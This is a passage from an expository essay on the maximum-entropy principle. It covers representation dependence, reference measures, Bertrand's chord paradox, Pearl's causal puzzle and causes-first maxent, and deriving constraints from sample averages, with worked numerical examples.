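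According to *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), the philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that people can use in reasoning. These aims conflict if every consistent sentence must have positive probability, because no program can then calculate all the probabilities. If a program could calculate them to any desired accuracy, it would eventually establish that a consistent sentence has a probability above 0. For an inconsistent sentence, a search through all proofs would eventually find a contradiction. Running both together would decide whether any sentence is consistent, which no program can do for languages with two-place relations. The uniform distribution avoids the conflict by giving many consistent sentences probability 0. With only one-place predicates, consistency is decidable, so the commuter can give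 "every train is late" a small positive probability and still calculate everything.

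## When redescribing the problem changes the answer

An older difficulty with maxent, unrelated to infinity, is that two people with the same facts can get different probabilities if they describe the problem in different vocabularies. This happens because maxent starts from equal weights on the states, and the states depend on the vocabulary. Critics raise this objection more than any other, and the standard examples come from *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Koller.

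### Colours and birds

Suppose we know nothing about an object and want to know whether it is colourful. If "colourful" is the only proposition in the language, there are two states, and maxent gives each probability 1/2. Suppose instead that the language has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means "red or blue or green". These three propositions make eight states, and the object is colourful in all of them except the one where all three propositions are false. Maxent gives each state probability 1/8, so the object is colourful with probability 7/8. Some of the eight states give the object more than one colour. If the colours exclude one another, only four states remain and the probability is 3/4. The evidence is the same in every version, and it entails only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

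In the other example, the evidence is that half of all birds fly. With the propositions "bird" and "flies", there are four states. Equal probabilities satisfy the evidence, because a flying bird and a flightless bird each get 1/4, so maxent gives "bird" probability 1/2. If we instead use the propositions "bird" and "flying bird", with the rule that every flying bird is a bird, there are three states: a flying bird, a flightless bird and something that isn't a bird. Equal probabilities again satisfy the evidence, but now "bird" has probability 2/3.

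The two vocabularies differ only in how finely they divide the things that are not birds. The first separates those that fly from those that don't, so non-birds get two of the four states, while the second puts them all in one state. More informative evidence about flying does not remove the difference. If 90 per cent of birds fly, the probability of "bird" is 0.41 in the first vocabulary and 0.58 in the second. Both give the same probability for "flying bird" once the evidence also fixes the probability of "bird".

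### New words and new descriptions

Maxent does pass a weaker test, language invariance, which requires that adding unrelated propositions to the language leave degrees of belief in the old ones unchanged. Suppose we add a proposition about a chess match to the commuter's language. This splits every state in two and adds at most log 2 to the entropy of any distribution, with exactly log 2 added when the new proposition has probability 1/2 independently of the old states. The maximum-entropy distribution over the old states therefore stays the same.

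Replacing "colourful" with three colour words is different, because it splits the colourful state into seven and leaves the colourless state whole. A distribution that gives "colourful" probability c can now have up to c × log 7 more entropy. This gain grows with c, so the maximum moves from c = 1/2 to c = 7/8. Maxent therefore violates representation independence, which requires that redescribing the same facts not change the answer. Halpern and Koller observe that maxent is unaffected whenever a redescription replaces every state with the same number of new ones.

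Maxent's language invariance counts in its favour, since some rival rules lack it. The centre-of-mass rule, which gave rain probability 0.85 when its chance was between 0.7 and 1, gives 0.806 once we add the unrelated chess match, and the answer falls towards 0.7 as we add more unrelated propositions. But maxent is not the only language-invariant rule. *Invariant Equivocation* discusses another, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the state probabilities. For the commuter who expects a delay of 5 minutes, it gives 0.637, 0.226 and 0.137, where maxent gives 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

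The same paper finds that maxent's answer does change if the language is extended to describe chances, with statements such as "the chance of rain is 0.8". Maxent then spreads belief evenly over the permitted chances, which gives rain probability 0.85, whereas maxent over "rain" and "no rain" alone gives 0.7. This doesn't violate language invariance, because statements about the chance of rain are related to rain. The centre-of-mass rule gives 0.85 either way, so the paper calls the contest between the two rules a 1:1 draw.

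### The price of representation independence

For a very wide class of methods, Halpern and Koller determine whether a better one could avoid the problem. In their framework, a method takes a knowledge base, keeps some of the distributions that satisfy it, and accepts whatever is true in all the ones it keeps. Entailment keeps every distribution that satisfies the knowledge base, while maxent keeps only the one with the most entropy.

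They begin with a strong requirement, robustness. Suppose we add a statement that links old vocabulary to new, such as "an object is colourful if and only if it is red, blue or green". This statement rules out no distribution over "colourful" and "not colourful", so a robust method must draw the same conclusions about "colourful" with it as without it. The theorem is that every robust method is essentially entailment. If a knowledge base entails that a probability is from 0.3 to 0.6, a robust method can add at most that it is not exactly 0.3 or 0.6. The proof assumes that the method works for state spaces of every finite size and for combinations of them. It also assumes that the method

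- accepts any statement that puts a probability between two bounds,
- still accepts a knowledge base after the vocabulary grows, and
- accepts any two acceptable knowledge bases combined.

These are mild assumptions, and maxent satisfies them if we limit it to closed sets of distributions.

Representation independence is a weaker requirement. It requires a method to give the same answers before and after every faithful translation. A translation replaces each proposition with a sentence in another vocabulary, and it is faithful if one sentence implies another exactly when their translations do. Translating both "rain" and "late" as the same proposition would not be faithful, because it would add the information that the two always go together.

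If the knowledge base is empty or everything in it is certain, such a method is again essentially entailment. To see why, suppose that a method gives "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1 when there is no evidence, and that red, blue and green exclude one another.

1. "Colourful" and "not colourful" can translate into "red" and "not red", so "red" must have probability α. By the same reasoning, so must "blue" and "green".
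2. "Colourful" can also translate into "red or blue or green", so this must have probability α too.
3. But the colours exclude one another, so "red or blue or green" has probability 3α, and 3α = α only if α is 0.

The theorem does not extend to knowledge bases with intermediate probabilities. Halpern and Koller describe a method that infers that a proposition has probability at least 1/3 when the knowledge base contains only the constraint that its probability is at least 1/4. In all other cases, the method infers only what the knowledge base entails. It is representation independent and goes beyond entailment, but it is not useful in practice.

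Their other theorem rules out most methods anyone would want. A method cannot be representation independent if it accepts bounds on probabilities and treats matters as independent when the knowledge base concerns only one of them. To see the conflict, suppose the commuter knows only that rain has probability 0.5.

By default, lateness is independent of rain, so "wet and late" is as probable as "dry and late". We can also describe each day by whether it rains and whether it is "odd", meaning either wet with a punctual train or dry with a late one. This description expresses the same facts, so rain and oddness must also be independent, which makes "wet and punctual" as probable as "dry and late". "Wet and late" and "wet and punctual" are therefore equally probable, and since they add up to 0.5, each has probability 0.25. The train is then late with probability 0.5, although the commuter has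 no evidence about trains. If we redescribe "punctual" as "exactly on time or early", the same argument gives "late", "exactly on time" and "early" a probability of 0.5 each, which is impossible.

Paris had already proved a similar result in 1994 for rules that always select a single distribution. He showed that no such rule satisfies his atomicity principle, which requires that answers stay the same when a sentence of a richer language replaces a basic proposition. Philosophers had run into the difficulty earlier. In 1961 Wesley Salmon used a criterion of linguistic invariance to defend his preferred method of induction, and a commentator pointed out that the method violated the criterion.

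These results weaken the objection as an argument against maxent in particular. Anyone who wants 0.42 for rain and a late train, or any other default conclusion of independence, has to accept that some redescription would change some answer. A critic who rejects this can draw only the conclusions that the information entails. A subjective Bayesian can also avoid the problem by starting from actual opinions and expressing the same opinions in each vocabulary, but the problem returns when the prior is supposed to represent having no opinion.

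The theorems don't show that any particular vocabulary is right, so they don't settle whether the probability of "colourful" is 1/2, 3/4 or 7/8. A defender of maxent still needs a reason for choosing the states that go into the calculation.

### Continuous quantities and reference measures

A continuous quantity has no finite list of states to count, so the choice of description is harder to overlook. A uniform density for a delay between 0 and 20 minutes has an entropy of log 20, or 3.00 nats. If the delay is measured in hours, the entropy is log(1/3), or −1.10 nats. This change of unit does not affect how densities rank by entropy, because it subtracts log 60 from the entropy of every density.

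Other changes of description alter how densities rank by entropy. Suppose a train takes between one and two hours to travel 100 kilometres, and we know nothing else. Maxent applied to the time makes every time equally probable, so the journey takes less than an hour and a half with probability 1/2. Maxent applied to the average speed makes every speed between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour equally probable. A journey of less than an hour and a half needs a speed above 66.7 kilometres an hour, which has probability 2/3. The entropy of the speed equals the entropy of the time plus log 100 minus twice the average of log time. Because that average differs from one density to another, the density with the most entropy for time does not have the most entropy for speed.

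The usual fix is to add a reference measure m, a set of weights over the possible values, and maximise −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx. When we switch from time to speed, m changes in the same way as p, so the ratio p/m stays the same and so does the answer. If m gives equal weight to equal intervals of time, it is proportional to 1/v² for speed, and both calculations give 1/2.

In the finite case, counting states amounts to using equal weights as the reference measure. Grünwald proves that if we fix the weights and carry them over to each new description, maxent gives the same answers in every description that can still express the evidence. In the bird example, if the single state "not a bird" gets weight 2, because it stands for two states of the other vocabulary, both vocabularies give "bird" probability 1/2. The objection to maxent then becomes a question about how to choose the weights.

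Jaynes's answer was to look for symmetries in what the reasoner knows. If two descriptions are equivalent given the reasoner's information, the weights should have the same form in both. The changes that turn one equivalent description into another make up what mathematicians call a transformation group. For example, if nothing we know depends on the unit of time, the weights must keep their form when the unit changes, and only weights proportional to 1/t do. When these are restricted to times between one and two hours, the probability of a journey under an hour and a half is log 1.5 / log 2, or 0.585. Starting from speed, with weights proportional to 1/v, gives the same probability.

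This removes the conflict between time and speed, but the answer now depends on which symmetry the reasoner accepts. If our knowledge would stay the same after adding a fixed amount to every time, rather than after changing the unit, the weights must be uniform and the answer goes back to 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the journey has no obvious way to choose between these symmetries.

### A chord at random

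The test case for Jaynes's method is a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the late 1880s. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a chord of the circle at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Three ways of drawing the chord at random seem equally natural.

| What is equally likely | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
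| --- | --- | --- |
| One end is at a corner of the triangle, and the other may be anywhere on the circle | The other end is on the third of the circle opposite that corner | 1/3 |
| Every distance from the centre, up to the radius | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| Every position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle | The midpoint is in a disc with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

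According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), the principle of indifference requires only that rotating the circle make no difference. All three methods meet this requirement, and so do many others. The book proves that every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent with it.

In 1973 Jaynes argued that the answer to Bertrand's problem should not depend on the circle's size or position, since Bertrand specified neither. Suppose someone throws straws from a distance onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. If a slightly larger circle, or one a little to the left, would give the same distribution of chords, only one distribution is possible. Under that distribution, the probability that a chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2.

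Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies that the same symmetries can yield every one of Bertrand's answers, because how they apply depends on how the chord is chosen. With straws, the lines stay fixed while we move the circle. But if we choose the chord by joining two points picked on the circle, moving or enlarging the circle moves the points with it. The probability is then 1/3, and again the circle's size and position make no difference. Drory also describes a simple experiment whose result agrees with a symmetry argument but differs from Jaynes's solution.

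Jaynes was right about straws, but symmetry cannot determine whether Bertrand's question is about straws. Little of the paradox remains once the selection procedure is explicit. Drory concludes that Jaynes's method is useful for finding a distribution when the principle of indifference is awkward to apply, but cannot remove the ambiguity.

### Does a vocabulary carry evidence?

Objective Bayesians such as Williamson accept that beliefs depend on language but deny that this makes them arbitrary. *Invariant Equivocation* argues that how many possibilities a reasoner distinguishes depends on the reasoner's evidence, so the choice of states is not arbitrary either.

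Sometimes the evidence favours one way of dividing up the possibilities. Suppose a coin came from one of three machines. Machine A makes coins with a chance of heads between 0.48 and 0.52, and the other two make coins biased towards heads. Giving each machine probability 1/3 looks reasonable. Someone could split machine A's range at 0.5 and count four equally likely possibilities, which would raise the probability of that range to 1/2. But the evidence is about three machines and gives no reason for the split.

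A harder case is someone who knows only the word "colourful" and then learns "red", "blue" and "green", along with the definition of "colourful" as "red, blue or green". Under maxent, their belief that an unseen object is colourful should rise from 1/2 to 7/8, or to 1023/1024 with ten colour words. They have only learned vocabulary, and it is hard to believe that a larger vocabulary is evidence about the object.

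Halpern and Koller have some sympathy for the idea that a language reflects its designer's assumptions. They point out that machine-learning researchers have long accepted that learning from data requires some initial bias. But they also imagine two agents that have made no observations yet and have different vocabularies because their sensors differ. If vocabulary counts as evidence, the agents may disagree about the distance to a tree, and each should change its estimate after they swap sensors, even though neither has observed anything.

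If a choice of words reflects knowledge, for example that most things in a paint shop are colourful, the reasoner can state that knowledge as a constraint, which would then apply in any vocabulary. This reply to the objection is therefore strongest where we could point to the evidence directly, and it helps little where there is none.

### Asking for less

One could instead require invariance only under reasonable redescriptions. Halpern and Koller say that we may want the same answer after replacing "colourful" with "red or blue or green", but have no reason to want it after replacing "red" with "sparrow". They propose starting from a set of prior distributions instead of one, updating each by minimum relative entropy, and accepting whatever holds in all the results. They prove that this method is invariant under a given translation exactly when the sets of priors in the two vocabularies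 correspond. Maxent starts from the uniform distribution alone, and uniform distributions correspond only if every state splits into the same number of parts. At the other extreme, if the reasoner starts from every distribution, the method reduces to entailment.

An intermediate set of priors contains all the distributions under which separate matters, such as weather and trains, are independent. With rain at 0.7 and a late train at 0.6, every prior in this set gives a probability of 0.42 for both. Describing the weather or the delays in finer terms does not change this. If the commuter knows only the chance of rain, the method leaves the probability of a late train anywhere from 0 to 1 but still implies that rain is irrelevant to it. The "odd" days above cause no contradiction, because they mix weather with trains and the method does not guarantee the same answer under redescriptions of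 that kind.

This seems the most attractive compromise. It gives up the answers that depend on counting states, such as 1/2 for a late train, but keeps independence as the default, which is often what people wanted from maxent. Someone still has to decide what counts as a separate matter, but that is easier than choosing a full list of states. The compromise keeps the weakness of any such default, since it would still treat the valve and the circuit on the ammonia tank as independent.

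The statistician Peter Walley uses sets of priors in a similar way to learn from samples. In one version of his method, if 3 of 10 marbles drawn are red, the probability that the next is red lies between 3/11 and 4/11, no matter how finely we divide up the other colours.

Grünwald restricts the questions instead of the redescriptions. He weights the observed values equally and uses maxent only for questions whose answers those values determine. He proves that the answers are then the same in every vocabulary that can express both the evidence and the question, and that they vary with the vocabulary if the values leave the question open. There is no evidence about "colourful", so the method gives no answer.

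It does give an answer for birds. "Half of all birds fly" means that a quantity equal to 1/2 for a flying bird, −1/2 for a flightless one and 0 for anything else has an average of 0. Giving these three values equal probability makes the probability of "bird" 2/3 in both vocabularies, so the answer no longer depends on the wording. But it isn't obviously a good answer, because we can't infer how many things are birds from how many birds fly.

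Equal weights on observed values can also be wrong. If the totals of two dice average 7, the method would spread belief evenly over the eleven possible totals and give a total of 7 probability 1/11, whereas counting the 36 combinations of faces gives 1/6. Grünwald would use the 36 combinations, since he reserves his procedure for problems with no natural list of states. The user therefore needs to recognise a natural list when there is one, which is much the same judgment that maxent requires.

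### The 2026 invariance theorem

These results are compatible with the theorem that Trésor and colleagues published in 2026, which derives relative entropy from the requirement that equivalent forms of a problem have the same answer, because the two methods use different inputs. For Halpern and Koller, the only input is the knowledge base, so the answer has to be worked out from scratch in each vocabulary. The 2026 theorem also uses a reference distribution Q, and one of its axioms fixes how Q changes when the description becomes coarser. If Q gives 1/4 each to red, blue, green and colourless, it gives 3/4 to "colourful" in the coarser description, rather than going back to 1/2.

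Halpern and Koller also prove a very similar result. If two priors correspond under a faithful translation, they still correspond after both are updated on the same evidence by minimizing relative entropy. So there is no disagreement about updating, and neither result determines which initial distribution to choose.

If relabelling the possibilities must make no difference, Q has to be uniform, and relative entropy updating becomes maxent. This condition cannot hold for every description at once, although Trésor and colleagues state it for all of them. If red, blue, green and colourless have equal weights, the odds of "colourful" to "colourless" are 3 to 1, and swapping those two names changes them to 1 to 3. Someone has to choose the description in which relabelling makes no difference, and Q is uniform only in that description.

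## When causal knowledge is left out

Two causes that maxent treats as independent can become dependent once the reasoner learns how a common effect behaves, even if none of that information concerns how the causes arise. Independence between separate matters, which looked like the part of maxent that best survives a change of vocabulary, is therefore less secure than it seemed.

### Rain and a strike

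Suppose the commuter gives rain (R) and a drivers' strike (S) a probability of 1/2 each. On this evidence alone, maxent makes them independent and gives "both" a probability of 0.25. The commuter then learns the company's rule, which is to cancel the train half the time when there is both rain and a strike, and always run it otherwise.

Let x be the probability of rain and a strike together. Rain and a strike each have probability 1/2, so the probability of neither is also x, and the probabilities of rain alone and of a strike alone are each 0.5 − x. The entropy is now the uncertainty about which causes are present plus the uncertainty about the cancellation. The second term is 1 bit when both causes are present and 0 otherwise, so it adds x bits on average.

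| P(rain and strike) | Entropy of the causes (bits) | Entropy from the cancellation (bits) | Total (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2.000 | 0.250 | 2.250 |
| 0.293 | 1.979 | 0.293 | 2.272 |
| 0.35 | 1.881 | 0.350 | 2.231 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.500 |

The entropy of the causes is flat near its peak at x = 0.25, so a small increase in x costs almost nothing, while the second part grows in proportion to x. Maxent therefore always moves some way beyond 0.25. It stops where the two effects balance:

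2 log₂((0.5 − x)/x) + 1 = 0.

This gives x/(0.5 − x) = √2, so x is 0.293 and P(S | R) is 0.293/0.5, or 0.586. A commuter who sees rain becomes more confident that the drivers are on strike.

The size of the distortion depends on how uncertain the effect is in each case. For any fixed probabilities of the two causes, maxent makes

P(both) × P(neither) / (P(R only) × P(S only)) = 2^(h(both) + h(neither) − h(R only) − h(S only)),

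where h is the effect's entropy in bits for that combination of causes. Independence requires the left side to be 1. If the company cancels 90 per cent of trains when both causes are present, P(S | R) is 0.541, and if it cancels all of them, P(S | R) is 0.5. Now suppose that rain and a strike together never cancel the train but delay it by a whole number of minutes from 0 to 59, all equally likely. P(S | R) then rises to 0.886. The length of the timetable's disruptions should have no bearing on whether rain is a sign of a strike.

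### Pearl's puzzle

The objection goes back to the 1980s. Lukasiewicz (2000), in *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy*, calls it the causality problem and credits it to Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* and a paper by Daniel Hunter. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, retells the example that Hunter called "Pearl's Puzzle". According to Hunter, Norman Dalkey discovered the puzzle and Pearl first used it against maximum entropy.

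Three people, A, B and C, are invited to a party. A and B each decide independently whether to go. C doesn't want to see them together, so C phones the host and stays at home if both have accepted. Before learning about the phone call, a reasoner gives each of the eight combinations probability 1/8. Learning about it rules out the combination in which all three come, and the other seven get 1/7 each. The probability that A comes falls from 1/2 to 3/7. A and B also become dependent, since B comes with probability 1/3 if A does and 1/2 if A doesn't. C's behaviour is certain if A and B both come and uncertain otherwise, so the method lowers the probability that both come, the reverse of what happened with the strike.

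Pearl (1988) argued in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* that almost every default rule either raises an expectation, as in "fire is typically accompanied by smoke", or suggests an explanation, and that existing logics neglected such causal distinctions. A maxent knowledge base also omits them, since the constraint P(E | R and S) = 1/2 is the same whether E is an effect of R and S or a cause of both.

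The 1/7 answer would be correct if a guest reported the next morning that A, B and C were not all there. Conditioning the eight equal probabilities on that report leaves seven combinations with probability 1/7 each, so finding out that A came should then lower one's confidence that B did. Janzing sees nothing wrong with this update, because it concerns what the reasoner knows about one evening. The mistake is to treat a rule about how C behaves as if it were a report of what happened.

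### Stating the causal claims

An objective Bayesian can reply that the commuter knows more than the constraints express. In *Objective Bayesian Nets*, Williamson (2005) counts knowledge of influence relationships, including causal ones, as background knowledge that the maximum-entropy distribution must respect. His theory also allows qualitative evidence that learning R should leave belief in S unchanged, which *Invariant Equivocation* distinguishes from evidence that the chances of R and S are independent. The commuter can therefore add the constraint P(S | R) = P(S). Since P(R) and P(S) are both fixed at 1/2, x must be 0.25.

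In the party example, however, requiring A and B to be independent is not enough. Independence doesn't fix the probability that either comes, so maximising entropy can still lower both probabilities to make C's decision more uncertain. It gives A and B each a probability of 0.427 of coming, instead of 0.5. The reasoner needs the stronger constraint that learning how an effect depends on its causes does not change the joint distribution over those causes.

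Independence constraints also bring back the risk that several distributions tie for maximum entropy. *Calculating the Prior Probability Distribution for a Causal Network Using Maximum Entropy* (2011) proposes maximising entropy under both linear and independence constraints, provided the constraints are consistent and the calculation converges.

Hunter had defended maximum-entropy inference in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference* (1986) as a rule for changing beliefs in response to new information, so an unjustified change in beliefs about the causes was a serious problem for him. According to Lukasiewicz, Hunter's *Causality and maximum entropy updating* (1989) proposed expressing causal evidence as the probability of a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if the causes were present, instead of as a conditional probability. Hunter proved that minimum relative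 entropy updating on such statements creates no new dependence between the causes of a common effect.

The reason is easier to see if each state includes both the causes and a list of what the company would do with the train in each of the four combinations of rain and strike. There are 16 such lists. The cancellation rule leaves two, each with probability 1/2: one cancels the train if both causes are present, and the other never cancels it. Each of the four combinations can go with either list, which makes eight states of probability 1/8. The company's choice now adds 1 bit of entropy to every combination, even a dry day with no strike, because the state includes what the company would have done. Making "both" more probable therefore no longer raises the entropy, so P(S | R) is 0.5. If the train is delayed by up to 59 minutes instead, each combination goes with 60 lists, and the answer is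 still 0.5.

This solution makes the list of states much longer. Five yes-or-no causes have 32 combinations, so there are more than four billion ways to assign a yes-or-no effect to each combination. The solution also requires the reasoner to assign probabilities to what would have happened had a day turned out differently, which some people find hard to make sense of. Hunter noted a shortcut for certain cases, in which the reasoner holds the joint distribution of the causes fixed and updates only the probabilities of the effect given the causes.

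### Causes first, then effects

The shortcut became a separate method, which first maximises the entropy of the causes, using only what the evidence implies about them. It then holds that result fixed and maximises the entropy of the effect given the causes.

For the commuter, the first step assigns probability 0.25 to each of the four combinations of rain and strike. There are no probabilities left to choose in the second step, because the cancellation rule fixes the effect in every case.

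| State | Ordinary maxent | Causes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, strike, cancelled | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| Rain, strike, runs | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| Rain only, runs | 0.207 | 0.25 |
| Strike only, runs | 0.207 | 0.25 |
| Neither, runs | 0.293 | 0.25 |
| P(S given R) | 0.586 | 0.5 |

A and B each come to the party independently with probability 1/2. C stays home if both come and otherwise comes with probability 1/2, so C's overall probability of coming is 3/8.

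Lukasiewicz extended this to any network of causes and effects in which each piece of evidence concerns one variable given its direct causes. The procedure takes the variables in an order that puts causes before effects. He proved that every such order gives the same answer, that the answer respects all the independences the network implies, and that the calculation splits into small separate maximisations. He also showed that ordinary maxent gets the right answer when every variable has at most one direct cause and the evidence fixes all the conditional probabilities.

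When some of those probabilities are missing, maxent can go wrong even on a simple chain. In Lukasiewicz's example, a burglary may set off an alarm, and the alarm may prompt Mr Holmes's daughter to phone him. Holmes knows only the probability that she phones if she hears the alarm. If that is 0.5, maxent gives the alarm a probability of 0.5 of sounding during a burglary, but if she is certain to phone, it gives 1/3. The probability falls because she may or may not phone when there is no alarm, but is sure to phone when there is one, and maxent gives more probability to the case that leaves more possibilities open. Maximizing entropy for causes before their effects gives 0.5 however reliable she is.

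Janzing and two colleagues proposed the same order in 2006 for numerical quantities. Suppose we know the mean and variance of the temperature, how often a heater is on, and the average of the product of the two. Ordinary maxent makes the temperature's distribution a mixture of two bell curves, one for when the heater is on and one for when it is off. That would be natural if the heater affected the temperature, but it is odd if the temperature causes the heater to switch on. Applying maxent to the cause first gives a single bell curve for the temperature and a probability of the heater being on that rises or falls smoothly with it.

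Janzing says these arguments were appeals to intuition, and in his 2021 paper he tries to give a better one. He starts by assigning equal probabilities to all causes and to all functions from causes to effects. When evidence restricts which pairs of cause and effect can occur, he assumes that two separate mechanisms enforce the restriction, one limiting the causes and the other limiting the functions. This rules out an agent who picks a function that would break the restriction for some causes and then prevents those causes from occurring with it. The causes-first rule follows from these assumptions. Applying the rule to long sequences of observations, together with the counting argument, gives the causes-first version of maxent.

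### Where the causal order runs out

The repair can also fail. In one of Janzing's examples, two quantities take the values 1 and −1, neither causes the other, and the evidence is that they always agree. The first step gives each value of the first quantity probability 1/2. No distribution for the second can then satisfy the evidence while keeping the two independent. They can be independent and always agree only if both are certainly 1 or both are certainly −1, and choosing either would go beyond what we know. Lukasiewicz's theorem avoids this case because it allows evidence to link variables only when they are an effect and its direct causes.

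Protecting the causes doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs about the effect either. Ingleby and West (2003), in *Casual influence coefficients*, consider specialists who can easily give the probability of an effect given one cause, but not given every combination of causes. They fill in the missing probabilities by maximising the entropy of the effect alone. Suppose the commuter knows only that the company cancels a quarter of trains on wet days and a quarter on strike days. If rain and strikes are independent, this method gives a cancellation probability of 0.18 when both are present, 0.32 when only one is, and 0.5 when neither is. Cancellation is then most likely without rain or a strike, which makes no sense if they cause cancellations in the ordinary sense. The method allows this because a "cause" in the graph is only something the effect depends on, and it need not make the effect more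 likely.

The two rules also differ widely in another of Janzing's examples, where ten stations in a line pass on a message and each can have it only if the one before it does. The message can reach any number of stations from none to ten, which makes 11 possibilities. Ordinary maxent gives each possibility 1/11, so the first station has the message with probability 10/11, and every station added at the far end raises that figure. The causes-first rule gives the first station 1/2 and halves the probability at each further step, so the message reaches the tenth with probability 1/1024. Ordinary maxent's answer for the first station is absurd, but 1/1024 for the tenth is a very confident claim to make with no information about how reliable the stations are.

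Experiments can supply some of the missing information. Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Joint interventional distributions from marginal interventional data*, extend the causes-first method to data from interventions, in which someone sets the value of a cause instead of just observing it. They prove that the solution still has the exponential form.

### A faulty method or missing evidence?

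Logarithmic loss helps to explain why 0.586 can be useful. If the commuter can't exclude a link between rain and strikes, x could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The ordinary maxent distribution has an expected loss of 2.272 bits whatever x is, while the causes-first distribution has an expected loss of 2 + x bits, which reaches 2.5 if rain and strikes always coincide. Maxent therefore hedges against hard-to-predict days being common. Anyone who finds 0.586 absurd is relying on knowledge that the constraints don't contain. If the evidence excludes any link, x is 0.25, and the causes-first distribution is the only one permitted, with an expected loss of 2.25 bits.

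This defence succeeds, but it makes maxent's default independence much less useful. Caticha's criterion preserves independence only while new information doesn't connect the variables, and a fact about a common effect involves both causes. The reasoner must therefore know in advance which variables are unrelated and state this explicitly. With 20 causes, there are 190 pairs to consider.

More data of the same kind will not help either. Landes and Williamson (2022), in *Objective Bayesian Nets for Integrating Consistent Datasets*, combine datasets that measure different variables, assuming the datasets are all the evidence. Suppose one perfect dataset records rain and cancellations, another records strikes and cancellations, and the company's rule and the true independence of rain and strikes are as above. Maxent then makes rain and strikes independent *given* whether the company cancels the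 train, which is wrong for a common effect, and yields P(S | R) = 0.571 instead of 0.5. Getting 0.5 requires either a dataset that records rain and strikes together or the knowledge that cancellations are an effect of both.

Blaming the method creates more serious problems. A reasoner who always takes causes first needs a causal order before assigning any probabilities, and the faces of a die have none. The reasoner must also give up the premise that all sequences that fit the evidence are equally probable, since Janzing's version gives equal weight to sequences of causes and then, separately for each of these, to sequences of effects. Hunter's version keeps the premise and applies it to states that include the mechanism, so anyone who accepts maxent for other reasons should prefer Hunter's version where the mechanism is known.

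The reasoner must still know whether a piece of evidence describes a mechanism or a single occasion. "A, B and C won't all be there" could describe C's policy of staying away when A and B both come, or it could be something learned from the guest list, and the two call for different beliefs about A. Janzing's rule of thumb is that a restriction that is simple to describe and excludes almost every possibility is unlikely to hold by chance, so one should assume that a mechanism enforces it. For example, if all the particles of a gas are on one side of a room, one infers that there is a wall. The party restriction excludes only one of eight combinations, which is far too few for the rule to apply.

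## From evidence to constraints, and learning from samples

The examples so far started from ready-made constraints, such as a 0.7 chance of rain or an expected delay of 5 minutes. Evidence usually comes instead as records of things like throws, draws or late trains, and someone has to turn these into constraints before maximising entropy. Different ways of doing this can lead to very different beliefs.

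### Sample averages and expected values

Jaynes's rule is to set the expected value equal to the sample average, which is how an average of 4.5 led to a probability of 0.347 for a six on the next toss of his die. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, pointed out that this is only one of several possible rules and that others give very different probabilities. He also examined an argument Jaynes gave for the rule and found it unsatisfactory.

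One problem is that the rule ignores sample size. An average of 4.5 gives the same constraint after 20 throws as after 20,000, yet a fair die averages 4.5 or more in about one in 200 runs of 20 throws, and practically never in runs of 20,000. Suppose we allow two standard errors either side of 4.5, where a standard error is the typical gap between a sample's average and the long-run average. After 20 throws, the long-run average could then be anywhere from about 3.8 to 5.2, and maxent's probability for a six ranges from 0.22 to 0.54. After 20,000 throws, that probability ranges only from 0.343 to 0.352.

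Another rule uses the whole range as the constraint. Maxent then gives the distribution for the end of the range closest to a fair die's average, so a six has probability 0.22 after 20 throws and 0.343 after 20,000. A 2005 paper on NASA's server, also called *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, instead gives the expected value a probability distribution that narrows as the sample grows, and converts it into a distribution over the maxent probabilities. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, likewise distinguish exact constraints from those that allow some deviation.

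Jaynes's rule does worst with tiny samples. If two throws average 6, both were sixes, and the only distribution with an expected value of 6 makes a third six certain. If two throws average 5, neither can have been a one, yet maxent assigns probability 0.02 to a one. Porta Mana (2017) uses these cases in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus* and says he would still give each face a probability of about 1/6 on the third throw.

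Jaynes can answer part of this. He specified a very large number of tosses, so the sample average is very probably close to the long-run average. He also thought that a probability describes information, so a reasoner who knows the average of 4.5 but nothing about the sample size may have nothing better to use. But the sample size is information too, and anyone who knows it should use it.

Another defence works for samples of any size. If we pick one of the recorded throws at random, its expected value is exactly 4.5. But like the conditional limit theorem, this defence covers only the recorded throws, not the next one. Porta Mana calls inference about the recorded throws "retrodiction" and inference about the next one "prediction", and complains that writers on maxent rarely make clear which they mean. Inferring the next throw from the recorded ones requires an assumption about how they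 are connected, and Jaynes's rule is one such assumption.

Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, defends maxent but gives up the rule that the expected value must equal the sample average. He thinks that errors from small samples come from misusing the method. He keeps the exponential formula but treats its multiplier as unknown and estimates it from the data with Bayes' theorem. The resulting expected value differs from the sample average by an amount that depends on the prior for the multiplier and shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a sample of size n. For example, suppose the prior for the die's multiplier is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 20 throws that average 4.5, the most probable multiplier gives an expected value of 4.19 and a probability of 0.28 for a six. After 20,000 throws with the same average, the expected value is 4.50.

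It remains unclear which average to use. Someone with a record of all 20 throws can also average their squares, their cubes or any other function of them. Matching every such average would force the probabilities to equal the observed frequencies. Maximizing entropy would then have no effect, and any face that had not yet come up would get probability 0. Caticha concludes that data alone supply no constraint, and that the reasoner must also know which quantity is relevant.

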